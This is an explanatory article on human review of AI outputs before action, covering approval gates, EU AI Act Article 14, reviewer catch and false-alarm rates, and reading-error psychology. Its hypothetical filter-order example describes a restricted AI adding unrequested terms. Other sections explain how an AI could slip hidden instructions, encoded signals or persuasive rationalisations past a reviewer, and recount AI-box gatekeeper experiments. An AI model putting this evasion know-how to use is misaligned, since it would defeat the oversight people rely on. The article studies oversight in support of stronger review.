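# Human review of AI outputs before action: can a reviewer detect hidden instructions or extra terms in a short message?

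## What is human review before action, and what is the reviewer looking for?

Human review before action is an arrangement in which an AI system can affect the world only through outputs that a person has read and approved. For example, the AI may draft an email, propose a command for a computer to run, or suggest a change to a program. An AI system under this arrangement is a *restricted AI*. The person who reads its output and decides whether to approve it is the *reviewer*. The *recipient* is the person or machine that gets the approved output, such as a supplier, a patient, a payment system or another AI.

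The restricted AI produces an output and stops. The reviewer reads it and anything else on the screen, which may or may not include the original request. The reviewer then approves, edits or rejects the output, and the software sends the message or runs the command only after approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little direction), calls this stop a blocking approval gate and reserves it for actions that are high-risk, irreversible or costly. Routine, reversible actions go ahead and are logged. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and a short window to cancel, 30 seconds in the guide's example.

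With a cancellation window, the action goes ahead if the reviewer does nothing, whereas a gate would block it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who reviewed students' chats with an AI, uses a distinction from Baum and Laux that covers this difference. A reviewer at a gate is *in the loop*, meaning that the process yields no output without them. Someone watching a cancellation window is *on the loop*, meaning that they stand outside the process and can change or override what it produces.

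The gate guarantees only that someone pressed a button. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, separates ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It warns that ceremonial review tends to replace substantive review when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

### From the gatekeeper to the approval prompt

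Writers on AI risk discussed human gatekeepers long before any AI system needed one. One early proposal was to keep a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to a person who would decide whether to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this idea in two role-plays, playing the AI in a private chat of at least two hours with a person who played the gatekeeper. He agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first run and $20 in the second if the AI stayed in its box. Both gatekeepers released him, and he refused to explain how he had persuaded them. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description because there were only two conversations and both were kept secret.

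Under the rules Yudkowsky later wrote up for the experiment, the AI could win only by persuading the gatekeeper to release it voluntarily. A gatekeeper who accepted a complicated blueprint without seeing that it gave the AI a way out did not lose. The experiment therefore tested whether the gatekeeper could resist argument, but not whether they could spot something harmful in an output that looked acceptable. Yudkowsky listed that case, the "Trojan Horse gift", as a variant for someone else to try.

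Ten years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a narrower design in *Thinking inside the box*: the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. They found considerable challenges even with this design. An oracle's answer has consequences only when somebody acts on it, so every user of an oracle is a reviewer.

Human review also has origins in engineering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, a person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses become training data. A single approval prompt today can serve all three purposes.

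Such prompts are now standard in coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found run-time approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. They note that one request to tidy up a login module can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and outside call.

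Reviewing AI-written code is separate from approving an agent's commands, though the same developer often does both. A permission prompt appears before a command runs, while code review happens before a finished change is merged into the shared program. The list of changed lines in a code review will not show that the agent also deleted a file elsewhere or sent data out while working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, advises teams to keep the two checks separate and reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

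In health care, an AI drafts a reply to a patient and a clinician reads it before it is sent. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations between therapy sessions, argues against requiring this for every reply. It argues that full review removes much of the tool's usefulness, and that as the AI becomes more accurate, the clinician's work shifts from judgment to watching for rare errors, which people do badly. It recommends that clinicians investigate flagged conversations and track overall quality instead. Its evidence comes from running a tool overseen this way, so the recommendation is not disinterested, but the point about rare errors does not depend on that evidence.

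The volume of office documents that AI tools can produce makes review difficult. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang report from an industry panel that an employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They report that the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20% to more than 80%, though these are rough figures from a discussion. A two-line email avoids this particular problem because the reviewer can read all of it in seconds.

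Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a human reviewer because only the user knows what the user wants. Requests are imprecise, and some of the missing context exists only in the user's head, so no model can supply it. The same paper also treats the wide adoption of approval prompts as evidence that the prompts work. This argument is much weaker, since vendors may adopt a prompt because it is easy to build or because it places responsibility on the user. Tate and Yang say organisations want a reviewer mainly for accountability, which a person has to bear because an AI tool cannot.

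### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An assistant that drafts purchasing emails would not normally count as high-risk.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

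Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The power to disregard or reverse an output puts a person on the loop. The article requires human confirmation before action only when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features. The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The article sets no minimum for how many bad outputs an overseer must catch.

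Nor does it apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. It left the wording of Article 14 alone and moved the dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

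A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI inside regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where the product's safety law gives at least equal protection. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin advises organisations not to treat the postponement as permission to wait, because the duties have not changed and take time to meet.

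*Automation bias*, the only psychological effect that Article 14 names, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It is narrower than trust, since relying on a calculator for long division is sensible. A reviewer shows automation bias by accepting a finished draft without making the comparison that the review step is for. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers of drafts nearly always see the AI's decision first. *Habituation*, the decline in attention that follows many harmless repetitions of the same request, builds up over time, whereas automation bias can affect the first message of the day.

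Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The same objection can be raised against the duty about automation bias, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still not compare the draft with the request.

### Forty filters

Suppose a buyer gives a restricted AI this request: "Accept the offer: 40 filters at €18 each, delivery 12 May." The AI prepares a reply to the supplier: "We accept your offer of 40 filters at €18 each, delivered on 12 May, on your standard terms and renewing quarterly."

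The quantity, price and date all match, and the order comes to €720. But the message contains two phrases that match nothing in the request. "Renewing quarterly" turns a single purchase into a recurring one. If each renewal repeats the order, the buyer will purchase 160 filters a year for €2,880. "On your standard terms" adds conditions from a document the reviewer has not seen. Both phrases are *extra terms*, meaning commitments, conditions or permissions that nobody asked for and that anyone reading the message carefully can see.

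They are not equally easy to judge. The renewal is a plain extra term, and everything needed to find it is in two short sentences. A careful reviewer who has the request and compares it with the message can, in principle, find the term every time. How often reviewers do so in practice has to be measured.

Comparing the draft with the request can also reveal a wrong or missing fact. If the draft said €81 instead of €18, or left out the delivery date, the reviewer could find the error by checking the request. The missing date is harder to notice for a reviewer who reads only the draft, because "We accept your offer of 40 filters at €18 each" is a complete sentence without it. The comparison would not reveal an error in the request. If the supplier had offered the 40 filters at €19 each, the reviewer would have to open the offer to discover that the request was wrong.

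The standard terms are an example of content that lies outside the message. A reviewer can see from the two sentences that the message refers to them, but can't tell what they add. They may fix the payment date, cap the supplier's liability or set the notice that the buyer must give to stop the renewals. The reference may also be harmless, perhaps because the supplier made the offer on those terms to begin with.

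Permission prompts have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Its example of a short prompt is a command to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, because the plan does not contain them. In all such cases the reviewer has to fetch the missing material, because reading more slowly will not reveal it.

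A persuasive case for a bad action is a different problem, because nothing in it has to be hidden. Suppose the AI attaches a note to the draft saying that the supplier has had two other enquiries today and that quarterly renewal locks in the price. By reading carefully, the reviewer can see what the AI proposes and how it argues for it, and can sometimes spot a step that does not follow, but cannot tell whether the enquiries are real or what the note leaves out. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it built an automated approver for Claude Code. It withheld the coding agent's own prose from the approver because the agent could generate rationalisations such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

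*Encoded content* is information carried by the choice among ordinary wordings, and only someone who knows the code can read it. For example, "Delivered on 12 May" and "delivery 12 May" mean the same to the buyer and the supplier, but a recipient who shared a code with the AI could take the choice between them as a signal. A reviewer who doesn't know the code can't detect the signal by careful reading, even in principle, because an honest draft might contain either phrase.

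A *hidden instruction* is content meant to make a recipient do something, which the AI has placed or worded so that the reviewer does not recognise it. More than one of the forms above can serve this purpose. If the recipient is a machine that opens and follows whatever document a message cites, a reference like "your standard terms" could carry an instruction just as a code could. The reviewer would have a fair chance of catching the reference, because it is visible, but no chance of catching the code.

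### Counting the reviewer's errors

A reviewer can err by approving a bad output or by rejecting a good one. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are bad, a reviewer who stops 16 of the bad drafts and 98 of the good ones makes 4 errors of the first kind and 98 of the second.

| | Bad output (20) | Good output (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects or corrects it | Catch: 16 | False alarm: 98 |
| Reviewer approves it | Miss: 4 | Correct approval: 882 |

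The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 98 of 980, or 10%. The *base rate*, which describes the drafts rather than the reviewer, is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 2%.

A catch rate is easy to achieve if false alarms are ignored. A reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of bad outputs, and one who tosses a coin catches 50% on average. If the reviewer in the table had a false alarm rate of 80% and the same catch rate, 4 of the 20 bad drafts would still be approved, but only 196 good ones would be. Bad drafts would then make up 4 of the 200 approved messages, or 2%, the same share as before review. With the original false alarm rate of 10%, they make up 4 of 886, or about 0.5%.

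The general rule takes one line. Write *p* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of bad outputs among those approved is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When *c* equals *f*, this reduces to *p*, meaning the review has cut the number of messages without lowering the share that are bad. Only the gap between the two rates shows that the reviewer can tell bad from good, so a useful study reports both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reported both in its test of approval screens, and found that the designs which lowered approvals of unsafe requests also slightly lowered approvals of legitimate ones.

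The share of rejections that are correct depends on the base rate of bad drafts. In the table, 16 of the 114 rejections are correct, or 14%. If only one draft in a thousand were bad, the same reviewer would still raise about 100 false alarms per thousand drafts, and fewer than one rejection in a hundred would be correct. People who face that many false alarms have a reason to ask for a less strict reviewer.

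Anthropic's automated approver illustrates the trade-off between catching dangerous actions and interrupting ordinary ones. A fast first stage let through 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions (the false-negative rate) and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones (the false-positive rate). A slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had blocked, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. Per 10,000 ordinary actions, needless interruptions fell from 850 to about 40, and the company accepted the lower catch rate to achieve that. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the 17% is uncertain by several points in either direction.

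An approval rate is the easiest figure for software makers to collect, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer approves bad actions or rejects good ones. Claude Code's users, for example, accept 93% of permission prompts. If 7% of the proposed actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 93% of prompts, but so would a reviewer who rejected 7% at random.

A message with two faults is also harder to score. If a reviewer strikes out "renewing quarterly" but leaves "on your standard terms", the supplier still receives a condition that nobody asked for. That review is a catch in a count of corrected drafts, one catch and one miss in a count of faults, and a failure in a count of clean messages.

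## How often do people catch a dangerous AI output when asked to approve it?

Published catch rates range from about one in twenty bad outputs to about nine in ten. The low rates come from people who approve an AI's actions in the middle of other work, while the high one comes from professionals whose whole job is to correct machine-generated text.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of manual approval on 1,053 people. Anthropic published it on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that auto mode, its automated approver, would a week later replace manual prompts as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

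Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

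The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The announcement gives no group sizes for this comparison. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so part of the drop could be due to which testers remained.

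The announcement also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers, so their 13.6% catch rate is hard to interpret. A rough substitute is the 3% of permission prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject. If the testers rejected harmless commands equally often, and 2% of all commands were dangerous, their review would lower the dangerous share of approved commands from 2% to about 1.8%. At the 5% catch rate seen late in sessions, the share would stay close to 2%.

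Anthropic had a reason to want a low human score, because the test supported a change to its own product. The testers also had less at stake than a developer would, since the files were not theirs and the project was not real. But they knew someone was watching, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The participants' level of skill is unclear. The company describes them as "paid developers" in a chart caption, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but as "paid professional testers" in the text of the announcement. The difference matters because someone who cannot read a command cannot tell that it is dangerous. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

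The items were commands, so the result may not carry over to prose. Prose may be easier to review, because anyone who reads English can understand "renewing quarterly", while a reader who doesn't know shell syntax may not understand a command. But a problem in prose may also be harder to notice, because two mild words in a polite email don't stand out the way a clearly dangerous command does among routine ones.

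Real commands can be harder to judge than the ones in this test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of automated approval for coding agents, gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, which can be safe in one folder and destructive in another. Approvers that judged only the text of such commands blocked the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

An experiment from outside the company had similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules that users wrote in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

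### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement, up from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. The rise does not prove that users became less careful, because the commands that trigger a prompt change as users adjust their settings.

The same users reject 39% of plans, the descriptions of intended work that the agent gives them to read before it starts. Users usually already have an opinion about what a plan covers. They may reject one just to ask for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, just as the 97% doesn't measure how often they miss dangerous commands. It does show that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to reject a plan.

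Survey evidence suggests that the same person can review one kind of output carefully and approve another without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentage matters less than the pattern.

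Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they have and the possible consequences. This approach is sensible if a dangerous request looks important, but it fails when the request looks routine.

Many users run agents without approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists user review as a contributing cause in 105 of its 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate, and those 80 cases wouldn't count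 toward one anyway because nobody reviewed the agent's actions.

Anthropic also compared real manual approval and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Although this comparison involves damage to real projects, it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

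### Noticing that an assistant has been compromised

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an outsider has tampered with their AI assistant. They recruited 303 people through an online research platform. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree and 39% worked in IT. Each participant worked through three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and replying to email.

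Participants saw one of three kinds of warning:

- a *static notice*, which appeared once at the start and warned of risks in general;
- a *persistent reminder*, which put a small icon and a warning beside every response from the assistant;
- an *interrupting alert*, which appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

The share of participants who noticed a problem was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The researchers defined noticing generously, counting anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked after the tasks whether they had seen anything unusual or questionable in the output. A participant could therefore use the assistant's bad output and still count as having noticed.

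Li and colleagues report that far fewer people, 2.7%, correctly identified the problem. They later give 2.7% for the static notice and 17.2% for the alert, and call both figures perception rates. The 17.2% is probably also a rate of correct identification, since the perception rate for the alert was 25.0%.

The paper's group sizes are inconsistent. The method section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the groups changed after random assignment, readers can be less sure that the warning, rather than some difference between the people, caused a higher rate.

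The percentages fit the sizes in the results table only as shares of tasks. The 8.6% rate matches 47 of 549 tasks, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. The other two rates are 36 of 180 tasks and 45 of 180 tasks. The nine-task difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the static notice and the two stronger warnings. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed an attack.

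Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise did no better than general users. These experts noticed problems in 6.8% of tasks with the static notice, compared with 9.6% for general users. The rates were 18.4% and 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% and 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and argue that expertise can make people more susceptible. The differences are too small to support that, especially since the alert group included only 21 experts.

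Participants were also poor judges of their own ability. Before the tasks, about three-quarters felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more than the rest. The stronger warnings reassured some people who had missed the problem. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

Every task in the study contained a problem, so its false alarm rate couldn't be measured either. Some of the increase under the stronger warnings may therefore come from people becoming more suspicious in general, without getting better at telling a good output from a bad one.

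### Review that removes most errors

The figures reported in medicine are much higher. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the original study, people other than clinicians made most of the corrections, but the review cites the figure in a passage on editing and approval by clinicians, so readers could wrongly conclude that clinicians caught nearly all the errors.

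*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared each version with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

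| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians cut the remaining ones by about half. These are net figures, because an editor can add one error while removing another. They also measure something different from the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, where each reviewer saw one bad item and either blocked it or did not.

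Halving the remaining errors is respectable, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easier ones. But some physicians seem to have barely read their notes. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out with a conspicuous row of question marks, which the physician is supposed to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

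Other errors gave the reader no such signal. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The resulting instruction to take the drug every four hours looked normal, but the missing condition had changed its meaning, much as an extra term would.

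Even people whose only task was to find errors missed some. To check their method, Zhou and colleagues had two annotators independently mark up the same 33 notes. Together they found 329 errors, but they both marked only 171 of them. Most of the errors that only one annotator caught were minor changes to ordinary English words, though 32 concerned clinical information.

There is plenty of evidence about errors and edits in AI-drafted messages to patients, but little about how often reviewers catch the errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies. In one of them, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That figure is the rate of dangerous drafts from one model in one specialty, and it doesn't show how often reviewers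 would catch them.

In another of the studies, a live pilot, clinicians used only 17.5% of the drafts in any form, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. Two other pilots reported that clinicians used 12% and 20% of drafts. These low rates don't show that clinicians reviewed the drafts thoroughly. A physician may ignore a dangerous draft because it is quicker to write a reply from scratch, which protects the patient even if the physician never noticed the danger. An edit doesn't prove that the physician caught an error either, since someone can shorten a wordy draft and leave the wrong dose in it.

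Later work also finds heavy editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which the drafts often lacked clinical context. Such frequent, visible faults give clinicians a reason to keep reading, but they still do not read everything. In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft documents said they checked 70% of the content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Some may have skipped only the passages they considered safe.

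### Why the rates differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each difference explains.

| Reviewers | Result | Told to look for faults? | How common were faults? | Where was the right answer? | Was reading the main task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers (Anthropic) | Blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands | No | One planted prompt per session | In their own knowledge of commands | No |
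| Users with a static notice (Li and colleagues) | Noticed a problem in 8.6% of tasks | Only by a general warning | In every task | In the task's files, for some scenarios | No |
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Cut significant errors by 91% | Yes | In 64% of notes | In the recording | Yes |
| Physicians (Zhou and colleagues) | Cut the remaining errors by about half | Yes | In 15% of notes | In their memory and the patient's record | No |

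Telling people to look seems to help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the detection rate more than doubled when the warning stayed on the screen or interrupted the work. But participants in the alert group still noticed nothing in three-quarters of the tasks, even though the alert was designed to appear at the suspicious output. The physicians who signed notes containing question marks also knew they were supposed to check.

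Frequent errors help a reviewer only if the reviewer notices that they are frequent. A transcriptionist found something to correct in almost every note, and the notes averaged about 38 errors of all kinds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a long run of ordinary ones. Every task in Li's study contained a problem, but nobody told the participants this, and most finished without finding out.

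Access to the right answer may matter more than either. A transcriptionist can play the recording and compare it with the text. Li and colleagues found that the alert worked best where participants could check the output easily. In the cover letter scenario, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert. It rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web search scenario, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email scenario, where checking took more effort.

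The last difference is the person's main task. One of Li's participants reported missing the warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems". A developer is trying to finish a program, and a permission prompt interrupts that work. Editing a clinical note is a task in itself, and in one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft.

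Reviewers can miss errors even when reading is their main task and the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Before settling on a rating for each image, they saw a suggested one that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

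The buyer of the 40 filters is partly in the transcriptionist's position, because the original request supplies the right answer. Otherwise the buyer is more like Anthropic's testers, because nobody has warned them about this draft, most earlier drafts were probably fine, and their job is buying filters rather than proofreading. None of these experiments tested an added phrase in a short email. Buyers could catch "renewing quarterly" well over 13.6% of the time, since the words are plain English, but there is little reason to expect them to catch it 91% of the time.

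## Why do readers miss an added term in a short text?

Some readers miss an added term because they skip it, while others read it without noticing that anything is wrong. Keeping the message short largely prevents skipping, but it helps much less with the second problem, which psychologists have repeatedly produced using single sentences of about a dozen words.

### Terms that people never open

The best-known evidence on agreements concerns people who did not read them. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

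In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 participants to sign up for NameDrop, an invented social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would take at least 15 minutes to read. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses about data sharing and the first-born child.

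Anyone who had read the clause about the first-born child would probably have remembered it, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well people notice a term in text they do read. It is relevant to the reviewer of a short message mainly when the message refers to a longer document.

### Reading for the expected meaning

Readers guess what a sentence means from the situation and what they already know, then accept words that roughly fit that guess. For example, most people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" as advice to treat every head injury seriously, but it literally means that people should ignore them all.

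Readers make a similar mistake when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" They usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson reported this effect, called the *Moses illusion* or *semantic illusion*, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might contain a wrong name, but participants who knew the right name still gave the ordinary answer to 52.3% of the altered questions.

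*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) tested 914 people in four experiments. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word, and could always choose an option meaning that the question had no answer. In the second experiment, 200 Americans chose that option for about a third of the altered questions and about 2% of the unaltered ones. They fell for 52.6% of the altered questions, and excluding facts they turned out not to know lowered this by only two percentage points. Because they so rarely chose the no-answer option for unaltered questions, confusion about the task can't explain why they caught so few of the altered ones.

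Financial incentives made little difference. In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for every right answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 altered questions, compared with 8.9 among students with no money at stake. They did not correctly reject significantly more of the altered questions, but they chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. A reviewer with more to lose may likewise hesitate more without noticing more added terms.

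Warnings help readers notice errors. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, describe an earlier experiment in which students read about Ronald Reagan's habits "as governor of Montana". Most of the students knew that Reagan had governed California, but only 24% noticed the mistake when asked to underline anything hard to understand. When the instructions said that some passages would contradict what they knew, 51% noticed it.

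Instructions that stress accuracy can also reduce the number of errors readers miss. In a Dutch experiment listed in *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), readers missed 32.9% of the errors when the instructions balanced speed and accuracy, and still missed 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy.

### Why knowing the right answer is not enough

In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) explain the effect by partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. Moses and Noah are both men from the Bible, and the rest of the question fits the story of the Ark, so people accept it.

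Earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit, which Kamas and colleagues review, ruled out several simpler explanations. One was that participants notice the error and politely ignore it. If so, they should have found it easy to report errors when asked, but they found this harder than answering the intended question. Another was that participants never took in the wrong word, but they spent at least as long on it when they missed the error as when they caught it.

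Refreshing people's knowledge also didn't help much. In two of those experiments, some participants studied the true facts before the test, such as the fact that Noah took two animals of each kind. According to Büttner's table, they still fell for 31% of the altered questions, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied. This is discouraging for human review, because a buyer who typed the request a minute ago may also fail to compare the draft with it, despite having the right answer in memory.

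Kamas and colleagues then tried printing the critical word in capitals. Participants still fell for 25% of the altered questions, compared with 34% without capitals, and they wrongly rejected more of the sound ones. In another experiment, some participants only had to say whether each question was faulty. They caught 62% of the altered questions, compared with 40% among people who also had to answer them. But they also called 11% of the sound questions faulty, compared with 5%. The researchers found no reliable gain in the ability to tell the two kinds apart, and most of the apparent improvement came from a greater readiness to call any question faulty.

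### What makes a wrong word easy to miss

The closer a wrong word is in meaning to the right one, the more often people miss it. In Erickson and Mattson's experiments, nobody accepted Nixon in place of Noah as the person who took animals onto the Ark. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, compared close substitutes, such as Moses for Noah, with more distant ones, such as Goliath. With unlimited time and instructions to think as deeply as possible, participants caught 30% of the close substitutes and 47% of the distant ones.

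Many phrases in business messages have close substitutes. "Dispatched on 12 May" looks much like "delivered on 12 May", and both concern the same shipment. But the first doesn't specify the arrival date, which could matter a great deal to a buyer who needs the filters that day.

Readers also check the main point of a sentence more carefully than its side remarks. In one of Baker and Wagner's experiments, 63 students read short paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything false. Some false facts were in a main clause, and others were in a clause between commas that interrupted it. Students caught 80% of the false facts in main clauses and 69% of those in interrupting clauses, after an adjustment for what each student knew. When "and" joined two clauses of equal weight, the position of the false fact made almost no difference.

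The students had read the side remarks. In a later multiple-choice test, they correctly identified what the text had said for 92% of the false facts in interrupting clauses. They must therefore have taken in most of the false facts they let through without questioning them.

A French experiment in Büttner's table found a larger effect. Readers missed 9.2% of the errors when the sentence emphasized the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals", and 34.1% when it emphasized another phrase. Kamas and colleagues object that the experiment had no matching true sentences, so the effect may partly reflect readers' suspicion of any emphasized phrase.

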